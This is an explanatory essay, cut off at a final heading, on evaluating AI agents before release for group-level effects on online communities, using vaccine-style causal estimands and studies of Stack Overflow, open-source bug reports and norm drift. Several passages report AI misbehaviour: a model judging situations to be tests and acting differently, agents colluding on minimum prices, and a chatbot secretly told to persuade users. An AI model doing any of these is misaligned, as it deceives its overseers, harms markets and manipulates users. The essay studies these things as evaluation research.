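# Testing AI agents before release for their effects on communities

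## What is tested before release, and what an effect on a group is

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, with some independence from the person who set it. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) treats anything as an agent if it can sense its surroundings and act on them by itself to reach a goal. One of its examples is a program that compares prices, picks an item and completes the checkout for its user. A chatbot that only answers questions could recommend the item but not buy it.

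Agents can also act among people, for example by welcoming newcomers to a forum, answering questions, removing abusive posts or introducing members to one another. Before release, developers mostly test such agents on single answers or single conversations. But even when the answers are good, the forum can become quieter or harder for newcomers to join. To catch such changes in advance, evaluators have to measure the community itself and say what they are comparing it with.

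A pre-deployment test is any evaluation done before the developer releases the agent to all its intended users, so a trial with a few hundred volunteers counts.

### Three routes into a community

Picture a gardening forum with 100 members. An agent can reach it as a participant, as a go-between or as a substitute.

A participant agent has an account and posts. Members read its posts, reply to them, and may pick up its habits. Such exchanges may become common. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic considers it plausible that interactions among agents will outnumber all interactions that involve people before anyone understands how to make the interactions among agents go well.

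As a go-between, the agent works on messages that people send to each other. It softens a draft before the author posts it, summarises a long thread, or decides which posts appear at the top of the page. This can change what members see on the forum even if the agent never posts under its own name. Gabriel and colleagues make the general point that people act through personal assistants, which also influence what information and opportunities reach those people.

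The substitute route differs from the others because the agent need not touch the forum. A member with blighted tomatoes asks an assistant in private and gets a good answer, perhaps a better one than the forum would have given. The forum never receives the question, so someone who likes answering tomato questions loses a chance to do so, and next year's reader finds no thread. Gabriel and colleagues want agents to complement human relationships, not replace them. Substitution is hard to evaluate because its only trace in the community's logs is the absence of posts.

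One product can use all three routes in an afternoon.

### The usual tests

Developers rely on three kinds of evidence before release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system misbehave. User studies record what people do with the system. Gabriel and colleagues say that static benchmarks are the norm. The researchers ask developers for more red-teaming in sealed-off environments and for long studies of how extended use affects people, including randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the agent.

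Most AI safety benchmarks test only for risks that people have already anticipated. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them. In 170 (81%), the designers had fixed in advance which risks to look for. Another 33 searched for new instances of anticipated risks. Only two were open to behaviour that nobody had foreseen. The reviewers' examples of such behaviour include herding among agents, which can appear only when there is more than one agent. Most of the benchmarks also score coarsely, with 166 (79%) relying mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates.

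Yu and colleagues propose correcting a model's failure rate on each type of harmful request by multiplying it by how often that type occurs in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hate requests, which look like similar scores. After the correction, the estimated failures are about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate. These numbers are more useful, but they still measure failures per query, and reweighting queries can't show what happened to a group such as a forum.

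Most benchmarks are isolated tests, meaning they score one response or one user's conversation without letting it affect anyone else. User studies can be isolated too. If 500 volunteers each talk to an agent alone, the study doesn't test a group.

### How often anyone evaluates social effects

Developers report little about social effects of any kind. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources, mostly from outsiders, that appeared after release. The scores covered seven topics, including bias, privacy, carbon emissions and the working conditions of content moderators. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 a concrete result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while third-party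 evaluations averaged 2.64.

Some of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They found the outside evaluations by searching for particular topics, so these nearly always had something to score, while a release report could score zero on every topic it didn't raise. The search method does less to explain why developers' own reporting scored so low. The 22 models in the sample from the second quarter of 2025 averaged 0.28, and the 11 from the following quarter averaged 0.66. Among the large developers, Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that build models, and one said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

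None of these scores counts tests of effects on communities. Reuel and colleagues separate properties of the model, such as bias in its outputs, from effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality. They left effects on society out of scope because those depend on how someone deploys the model. The scores therefore cover model properties, which a developer can often check without knowing who will use the model or where. They are a bad sign for the testing of effects on society, which is harder, but they don't measure it.

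*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) comes closer to the question because it covers agents proposed for socially useful work such as disaster response, public health and online safety. Of the 112 papers it reviewed, 36 were conceptual studies, 30 used simulations, 12 used offline benchmarks, 11 were user studies and 5 were field studies. Most or all of the rest were literature reviews or mixed designs. Only 28 papers reported any deployment or small-scale test with real users. The recent wave of agents built on language models hasn't changed this much, as 19 of 76 newer papers reported such a test, compared with 9 of 32 from before 2023.

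These counts are approximate. Two language models did the first round of labelling from titles and abstracts. A human independently coded 50 of the papers and agreed with the models on the type of evaluation in just under three-quarters of them. A paper could also contain a field study that its abstract doesn't mention, although an abstract probably would mention one.

The survey also found that 82 of the 112 papers name no place in the title or abstract, and only 14 name a particular country, city, region or population. This may matter more for effects on groups, because it is hard to test what an agent does to a community without first deciding which community to study.

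### What Anthropic's tests count

Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, a document that reports the results of their tests. The useful detail to look for in a card is the unit that each test counts.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports single-turn tests, where the model answers one request, and multi-turn tests, which run through a conversation. A new multi-turn set covers election integrity, which concerns a whole public, but it scores individual responses. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses on this set than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

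A later card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A critical post by cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), quotes the method for part of the card's behavioural audit. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, a judge scores it from 1 to 10, and the card gives the share of transcripts that score 6 or more. The share was 43% on a measure of whether the model privately treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a real choice. This complicates any pre-deployment test, including a test on a group, because an agent may behave differently on a forum if it thinks the forum is a test.

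*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers what is new in the same card. The headings include biological threats, malicious influence campaigns, sandbox escapes and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent will read). None names a human community. One heading, "The Anti-Swarm", may refer to a test with several agents, but the heading alone is weak evidence of what the section contains.

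Anthropic does test groups as a whole, and *Patterns and problems* describes several of these tests, in which all the members are AI agents. In one experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option. Individual agents held the decisive facts, and they had to speak up and be believed for the group to choose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was correct close to 100% of the time.

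In a pricing game, Anthropic gave three to eight agents identical costs and told each to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel for communication. When they had no channel, they watched a public listings board and matched each other's prices to the penny.

These experiments measure the right kind of thing, because price floors and majority votes are properties of a whole market or group. But they include no people, so an experiment with four copies of Claude can't establish whether a gardening forum goes quiet when half its members start using an agent.

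### Two histories of one community

Suppose the forum could run through the next six months twice from the same starting point, once with the agent and once without it. The group-level effect is the difference between the two outcomes. It can be a difference in anything an evaluator can measure about the forum, such as the average number of posts, the number of newcomers who stay, or how often people who disagree reply to each other.

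Only one of the two histories happens, so evaluators have to estimate the other. Using the forum's own past as the estimate can mislead badly. Suppose the average member posts 5 times a week in September, the forum adds the agent in October, and the average is 4.5 by December. Gardeners have less to talk about in winter, and if the average would have dropped to 4 without the agent, the agent's effect is a gain of half a post a week. Comparing December with September would instead show a loss of half a post.

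For a fair comparison, the history without the agent should also include other AI, since some members will use another company's assistant either way.

### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

Statisticians who study vaccines face this problem because a vaccine can protect people who never had it, by stopping their neighbours from infecting them. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that causal inference generally assumes one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the treatment, and that this assumption usually fails with infectious diseases. Statisticians call this failure interference. Spillover is the effect on people who don't use the treatment, or here the agent, themselves. In 2008 Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects that remain meaningful under interference, and *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates them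 for vaccination.

They carry over to the forum with little change. Suppose every member posts 5 times a week without the agent. Half the members are then randomly assigned to use an agent that helps them write. Users now post 6 times a week and non-users 3, perhaps because somebody with an agent has already answered by the time a non-user arrives.

Let *p* be the agent share, here the proportion of members who use the agent. Y(1, *p*) is the average number of weekly posts by each user of the agent at that share, and Y(0, *p*) is the average for non-users. In the forum, Y(1, ½) = 6 and Y(0, ½) = 3 when half the members use the agent, and Y(0, 0) = 5 when none do.

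| Effect | What it compares | Formula | Posts per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Users with non-users in the same forum | Y(1, *p*) − Y(0, *p*) | 6 − 3 = +3 |
| Indirect | Non-users with members of a forum that has no agent | Y(0, *p*) − Y(0, 0) | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Total | Users with members of a forum that has no agent | Y(1, *p*) − Y(0, 0) | 6 − 5 = +1 |
| Overall | The whole forum with a forum that has no agent | *p*·Y(1, *p*) + (1 − *p*)·Y(0, *p*) − Y(0, 0) | 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 |

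The overall effect is the group-level effect on average posting. Over 100 members, it takes the forum from 500 posts a week to 450.

An ordinary A/B test gives a new feature to a random subset of people and compares them with the rest. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* uses a new way of ranking a news feed as its example. In an A/B test of the agent, a developer would see users posting 6 times and non-users 3. The agent would seem to double participation, although participation in the forum has fallen. The test correctly measures a direct effect of +3 posts, but two thirds of that difference comes from non-users posting less, and the effect on the community as a whole is negative.

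In the table, the total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect effect: 3 − 2 = 1. The overall effect is the indirect effect plus *p* times the direct effect: −2 + ½ × 3 = −0.5. If the direct and indirect effects stayed at +3 and −2 at every agent share, the overall effect would turn positive once more than two thirds of members used the agent. But there is no reason to expect them to stay constant. Non-users who post 3 times a week when 50 members use the agent may stop posting when 90 do. A result at one agent share is therefore weak evidence about another, which is a problem because tests tend to happen at low shares and full release at high ones.

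The average also doesn't show the change in who writes the posts. The half of the members who now use the agent wrote half the posts before it was introduced, and they now write 300 out of 450, or two thirds. An evaluator who cares about this would want that share as well as the −0.5. Whether 50 fewer posts a week is a loss depends on the forum, since some have too many.

The notation relies on two assumptions, both stated in *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial of a health programme in Honduran villages. The first is that spillover can happen within a village but not between villages. The second is that a person's outcome may depend on their own treatment and on the proportion of treated households, but not on which households are treated. Villages some distance apart may come close to meeting these assumptions. Online communities often won't, because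 the same people belong to several forums, and giving an agent to the busiest moderator does not have the same effect as giving it to somebody who never posts. The four effects are still the right quantities to measure, but they are harder to estimate there.

### Harms that look similar

If the agent tells 30 members to use ten times the safe dose of a weedkiller and their gardens die, the harm is serious, but it is a sum of individual harms. Each member would have lost the garden even if the forum had no other members. In the terms of the table, the indirect effect is zero and the overall effect is *p* times the direct effect, so an evaluator can find the fault with an isolated test and calculate the total damage by multiplication. The evaluator needs a group test to find out whether members repeat the advice until people who never used the agent believe it too.

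Bias in what an agent writes can be tested without a forum. If the agent answers members with foreign-sounding names more curtly, an evaluator can discover this by sending it the same question under different names. Whether those members then post less or leave, or whether others start to copy the tone, is a separate fact about the forum. Reuel and colleagues make much the same distinction, treating the measurement of bias in outputs as an evaluation of the model and saying that linking it to systemic discrimination requires an evaluation of society.

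Harm can also build up over one person's long conversation with an AI. Gabriel and colleagues note that people's relationships with AI companions can last months or years, and cite a 2023 update to the companion chatbot Replika that reportedly left many users devastated because their partners no longer seemed like themselves. A multi-turn test can catch some of these harms that a single-turn test would miss. But however many turns it has, it still involves only one person, whereas a test on a group involves several. One person's conversations can still affect a group. Someone who spends every evening with a companion and stops visiting a forum has substituted the companion for the forum. The forum loses a member, even if that person is happier than ever.

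## Why testing each interaction separately can miss effects on groups

The argument that isolated tests are not enough has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An isolated test gives a score that depends on one exchange.
2. Some outcomes for a community depend on how many exchanges combine.
3. So two agents with equal scores can affect a community differently.

A made-up case shows that the conclusion is at least possible. A hundred members of the gardening forum each ask an agent which tomato to grow, and there are ten equally good varieties. One agent recommends the same variety to everybody. Another spreads its recommendations evenly, so that ten members grow each variety. An evaluator who scores the answers one at a time gives both agents the same mark. Then a new blight kills one of the ten varieties at random. With the varied advice, ten members lose their crop. With the uniform advice,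 there is a one-in-ten chance that all hundred lose it and a nine-in-ten chance that nobody does. Either way, each member's risk is 10%, so the expected loss is ten crops. But members who lose a crop can usually get spare plants from other members, unless everybody has lost theirs.

Almost by definition, tests that score each interaction separately can't measure how interactions relate to each other. Averaging the scores over thousands of prompts doesn't change this, because the average is the same however the answers relate. Whether effects on communities depend on these relationships is an empirical question, and so is how large the effects are. There is evidence on four ways interactions might combine, mostly about chatbots, which people have used for longer than agents.

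### Good answers that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most, and with five ideas they roughly caught up with the highest scorers.

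The researchers then converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea brought stories 0.87 points closer to the average, and access to five brought them 0.72 points closer. These shifts are small, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, and the shifts equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma in which each writer gains by taking the idea but readers get a narrower collection.

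A judge who read one story at a time would rightly approve of the AI's help with that story. The writers never saw one another's work, so the similarity between their stories came from a shared source, not imitation. Similarly, when many employers use one screening model, they can all reject the same applicants.

Members of a group may get similar answers even if they use different assistants. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 language models, collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. On a scale where 1 means that two embeddings match exactly, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the same developer both produced "Empower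 Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

The original study compared those figures with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers on the same topic would score higher than that. Their baseline was pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so they still show some convergence against this baseline. It is still unknown whether the models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from crowdworkers to find out, but didn't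 use them as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Private answers that replace public ones

Programmers can ask ChatGPT instead of posting on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, much as the gardener with blighted tomatoes asked an assistant instead of the forum. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, since the comparison sites probably lost some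 posts to ChatGPT too. Votes on posts hardly changed, which suggests that ChatGPT was not just replacing poor questions.

The number of new questions kept falling, from 1.34 million in 2022 to 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). In July 2026 there were 1,442, compared with 207,204 in the peak month of March 2014. ChatGPT can't be the only cause, because yearly totals had been drifting down since 2016 and new users had long complained of hostile moderation. The later figures also lack a comparison group, so the 25% fall is better evidence of ChatGPT's effect, even though the later fall is far larger.

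Basic questions declined fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the difficulty of a sample of Python programming questions. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. But the total was shrinking, so if these shares held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions would still have dropped from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025. A study of questions up to 2023, summarised by Knowledge at Wharton, did find some early growth. The number of questions that combined topics in new ways rose 3.9% after ChatGPT's launch, while the number on existing topics fell 13.4%.

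People's roles on the site also changed. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) followed users for a year before and a year after the release. People who had mostly asked questions now asked fewer and answered more. Their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Established answerers posted fewer answers. Kim and colleagues also suggest a possible self-reinforcing cycle, in which contributors get less help and company in return as others leave, and so lose interest themselves.

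An isolated test of ChatGPT's programming answers would have missed all this, and its scores might even have been highest where public posting fell most. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the falls tended to be largest for the most widely used programming languages, which had supplied the most training data. ChatGPT's answers were probably best in those languages, which would have given people less reason to ask in public.

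### Useful contributions that swamp reviewers

Volunteers called maintainers look after most open-source software, and they have to read every bug report they receive. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes the first wave of AI-written reports as made up, citing functions that don't exist and crashes that never happened. curl stopped paying rewards for security reports in February 2026. Testing each interaction separately would catch that kind of report, because each one is bad by itself.

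The reports that came later were harder to deal with. Stenberg describes them as "High quality in large volumes". Each takes hours or days to assess, few include a fix, and people who run the same tools report the same flaws. If ten people accurately report the same flaw, nine of the reports are nearly useless. A report's value therefore depends on what other people have already sent, which a score for that report can't include.

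Volume is a problem even without duplicates. Suppose a project's volunteers have 40 hours a week between them and each report takes eight hours to check. They can check five reports a week. They have no backlog when four arrive each week, but if seven arrive, the backlog grows by two a week and passes 100 within a year, even though the reports are no worse than before.

*Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes both problems at QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another. One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes, and a single bug report ran to nearly 4,000 words. The project stopped routing security reports through one volunteer's mailbox when the volume became unsustainable. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey, which found that the largest projects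 suffer most and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern.

These accounts come from people struggling with the load, and nobody has compared similar projects with and without AI reports. They are still good evidence that the mechanism exists, since it requires little more than a fixed number of reviewing hours. One remedy is to filter reports before submitting them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

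### Small nudges that may add up

If a chatbot mentions a policy favourably once, in a chat about household budgets, a test of that reply would probably not flag it. But repeated mentions over months might change the user's mind, and if this happened across millions of users, it might change the result of an election.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion on 3,160 registered voters in the United States. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The rest used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive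 conversation on the subject at the end.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. Although the researchers had added features to get people talking about the economy, 40% of the participants who had the covert version never encountered the subject. But rarity doesn't explain everything. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings to raise it heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the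 small nudges built up over time.

An evaluator who had tested only the open conversation would have overestimated the covert campaign's effect about tenfold, whereas the usual worry is that isolated tests underestimate effects. A test of one conversation can err in either direction because it doesn't measure how often such conversations happen.

The experiment covered one low-profile policy and a deliberately restrained chatbot. It also compared individuals, so its estimate doesn't isolate anything that persuaded users passed on to friends. Velez and colleagues add that even an effect this small could matter in a close election. That would be a simple group effect, in which small individual changes add up to cross a threshold.

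### The case for isolated tests

Jiang and colleagues detected similarity without recruiting a community, by comparing many outputs with each other. A developer can do this with the same equipment as an ordinary benchmark. Batch tests can also measure other properties. For example, an evaluator could point fifty copies of an agent at the same software and count how many different flaws they report, which would reveal duplicates before any maintainer has to read them. Velez and colleagues argue similarly that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it by comparing responses to the same prompts. Evaluators therefore miss some group effects because they score outputs one at a time, which is easy to change.

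A developer could improve a batch's similarity score by rewording the request without giving a community many new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the measured variety of metaphors this way, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective rewordings, but the number of different ideas didn't reliably increase. Batch scores also don't measure what members post, because people edit or ignore suggestions. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, about 12% of the writers who could ask for an idea never did.

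Tests of whole conversations are improving as well. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each. They scored the models on 809 measures, such as whether a model helps a student to reason or just does the homework. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the others. In the conversations that human experts reviewed, their majority verdict matched the automated judge's 83.3% of the time. Longer conversations can produce very different results. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that three models gave safe responses to a persistent adversary 85–100% of the time at first and 15–44% of the time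 by turn 101.

Tests like these work well for faults that appear when one person uses a model, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025. ImpactBench has a social category that includes relationships and culture, but each conversation has one simulated user, and the score measures the model's behaviour, not its later effects on people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say their scenarios are stress tests, so the failure rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They also say the test can't represent slow processes such as dependency or changes of belief. Longer conversations would help with those processes, but the test would still miss effects such as a forum losing its members, because each conversation would still have only one user.

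The group effects that these tests miss vary widely in size, so a small effect in one place is a poor reason to expect a small one elsewhere. Velez and colleagues measured a shift close to zero, and Doshi and Hauser's stories moved by less than one point in a hundred. If these results were typical, developers would lose little by ignoring group effects. But the fall on Stack Overflow was 25% in six months, which is a large effect.

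Isolated tests have practical advantages. A developer can rerun the same prompts on every new version and know which model produced a bad answer. Velez and colleagues needed twelve weeks with their participants, and a developer may have replaced the model in that time. It is also hard to assign responsibility for what happens to a community. OpenAI, its competitors and Stack Overflow's own moderators may all have contributed to the site's decline, and the reports that flooded QEMU came from users who chose to send them. These are good reasons to run isolated tests first and fix the problems they reveal, but a good score on them still isn't evidence about how the model will affect a community.

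### What outputs can reveal and what needs people

Evaluators can calculate some group effects from outputs alone. They need to test with people when an effect depends on how group members respond, especially to each other.

| Mechanism | What outputs can show | What depends on people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity | How alike the agent's suggestions are | Whether members edit, ignore or copy them |
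| Substitution | How good the private answers are | Whether members stop posting, and whether others then leave |
| Congestion | How many submissions are duplicates | How many people submit, and whether reviewers quit |
| Accumulation | Whether the answers lean one way | How often the subject comes up, and whether opinions change and spread |

Evaluators can predict some effects of congestion with arithmetic. The number of submissions and the reviewers' hours are enough to calculate the backlog, but not to predict when a tired volunteer will give up.

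Whether people use a chatbot in place of an online community depends most on the community. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with programming communities on the discussion site Reddit that covered the same topics. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on Stack Overflow fell sharply, while posting on Reddit showed no detectable decline. The researchers think Reddit's stronger social ties protected it, which is plausible, although they didn't measure those ties directly. Both sets of programmers had access to the same chatbot, so an evaluator who looked only at its answers could not have predicted which community would shrink.

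## How an agent can shift a group's norms, and how to measure it

An evaluator also can't learn from an agent's outputs what members of a community expect of one another. On the gardening forum, people might put the plant's name first in a thread title, and return in autumn to report whether the advice they got worked. An agent could change both habits, but members keep them up for different reasons, so an evaluator needs different evidence to tell whether each has changed.

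### Conventions and social norms

Putting the plant's name first is a convention. Members who expect everyone else to do it have good reason to do it too, because otherwise nobody will find their threads. Reporting back is a social norm, which takes effort and mostly helps strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), following a convention immediately benefits the person who follows it, while following a social norm almost never does.

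The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains why people follow social norms in terms of two beliefs they hold about their group. An empirical expectation is the belief that enough other members do the thing. A normative expectation is the belief that enough other members think one ought to do it, and may punish those who don't. People prefer to follow a social norm provided they hold both beliefs, while the first is enough for a convention. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) argues that norms do not exist apart from such beliefs. A forum's logs can therefore provide only indirect evidence of its norms.

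An agent can weaken a norm through either belief. If it answers most questions, members will see fewer reports from other gardeners, and may also conclude that nobody is waiting for theirs. *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (Christakis, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 groups could contribute to something that benefited everyone. At first, over 60% contributed. When the researchers added a few selfish bots, which the players took for people, the groups eventually stopped cooperating. Cooperative bots had the opposite effect. Bicchieri's account predicts both results, since the bots changed what people could expect of the others.

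Developers can test whether an agent follows a community's existing norms. For example, *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) used language models, with human supervision, to judge whether GPT-4's replies conformed to the norms of online health communities. But an agent that follows all of a community's norms can still change them. If it welcomes each newcomer within seconds, members may stop feeling that they should welcome newcomers themselves.

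### What counts as drift

Norm drift is a lasting change in what members do and expect of one another. Someone who spends an afternoon writing with an agent may sound like it until the evening, but that isn't drift. *Technohybridism* (2026), on how AI changes the language of whole societies, treats an effect that fades after the session and doesn't reappear in unassisted writing as evidence against a lasting change. An evaluator can therefore remove the agent and see what members write without it.

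*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tests whether a community's language keeps moving in the same direction or merely fluctuates. It uses lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between the change in one period and the change in the next. This is positive if shifts tend to continue and close to zero if each change is independent of the last. The gardening forum could still produce a positive result without any lasting change, because talk of frost grows for weeks every autumn and then recedes.

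Some lasting changes would have happened without the agent. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) studied a community that promoted eating disorders, whose members respelled their hashtags to get around a content ban. If an agent had joined in the same month as the ban, the new spellings would have looked like its effect in a before-and-after comparison.

A community's norms can also shift because its membership changes, even if no member's behaviour does. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. Its communities developed distinct ways of writing, although long-standing members did not significantly change how they wrote. Newcomers joined communities that already wrote as they did, and the voting system tended to retain those who fitted in. Similarly, if an agent softens everyone's drafts and the blunt gardeners leave, the forum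 becomes gentler even if nobody's own manner has changed. This is still drift, but fixing it means winning back the people who left rather than changing anyone's habits.

An evaluator can tell the two apart by following the same members over time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) splits each member's posts into an earlier and a later half and averages the embeddings of each half. It measures how far each member's average moved between the halves, whether members moved in the same direction, and whether they moved closer to the centre of the group.

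### Surveys and sanctions

The most direct way to measure expectations on the forum is a survey with three questions: whether each member thinks people should report back, how many members they think do, and how many they think believe that people should. The answers can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. This mismatch is called pluralistic ignorance. An evaluator who asked only for personal opinions would have missed it, and Bicchieri reports that people's behaviour follows what they think their group believes more reliably than what they believe themselves. Surveys can't reach people who have already left, and what members expect doesn't always match what happens.

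Sanctions are easier to collect from logs, although some norms have none to count. *MoltNet* (2026) counted verbal objections on Moltbook to a wave of machine-formatted messages. Of the 886 posts that discussed the messages, 305 (34%) were complaints. But a count of objections is hard to interpret without a count of violations. If a forum's monthly objections fall from ten to two, members may be breaking the norm less often, or they may have stopped caring about it. The share of violations that drew an objection is still 50% if violations fell from 20 to 4, but it has dropped to 5% if they rose to 40. A moderating agent may also remove violations before any member can object, in which case the rate of objections falls to zero whether or not the norm survives.

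### Distance from earlier language

A forum's old posts show how its members used to write. In *No country for old members*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues (2013) used posts from two beer-review sites to build a separate language model for each month. Each model is far simpler than the ones behind chatbots, and is essentially a table of how probable words or short sequences of words are in that month's posts. The researchers then measured how surprising a given post would be to somebody who knew only that table.

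The measure of surprise is cross-entropy. In the simplest version, which uses single words, a post with words w₁ to w_N has this cross-entropy against month *m*:

H(post, *m*) = −(1/N) × [log₂ P_m(w₁) + … + log₂ P_m(w_N)]

Suppose a gardener writes "my tomatoes have blight". In September's posts, the probabilities of the four words are 1/32, 1/64, 1/32 and 1/256, which correspond to 5, 6, 5 and 8 bits of surprise. The average is 6 bits. If the gardener writes "Phytophthora" instead of "blight", and that word has a probability of 1/16,384, the last figure rises to 14 bits and the average to 7.5. Now suppose an agent always uses the Latin name and members pick it up. By June "Phytophthora" might be as common as "blight" was, and the second sentence would score 6 bits against June's model but still 7.5 against September's. (Real models reserve some probability for words they haven't seen, since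 a probability of zero would make the surprise infinite.)

To measure drift, an evaluator can freeze the model from before the agent arrived and use it to score each later month. If the average score rises from 6.0 to 6.6 bits on the forum with the agent, and from 6.0 to 6.4 on a similar forum without it, the agent's estimated effect is 0.2 bits. The other 0.4 bits are attributed to influences the two forums share, such as winter.

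Members may not all change at the same speed. On the beer sites, members first moved towards the community's language and then stopped adapting, typically a third of the way through their time there, whether they stayed one year or ten. If this held on the gardening forum, an agent's influence would appear first among newcomers, and an average over all members would understate it. But *All Who Wander* (2015) found a different pattern among people who took part in many communities. They didn't grow more distant from each community's language, and when the comparison included frequent content words, they kept getting closer.

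*All Who Wander* also warns that cross-entropy tends to be higher in communities with larger vocabularies, so samples should be of similar size. A larger problem is that the method measures wording, which may not change when a norm does. For example, gardeners could stop expecting one another to report back but keep using the same words.

### The tangram experiment

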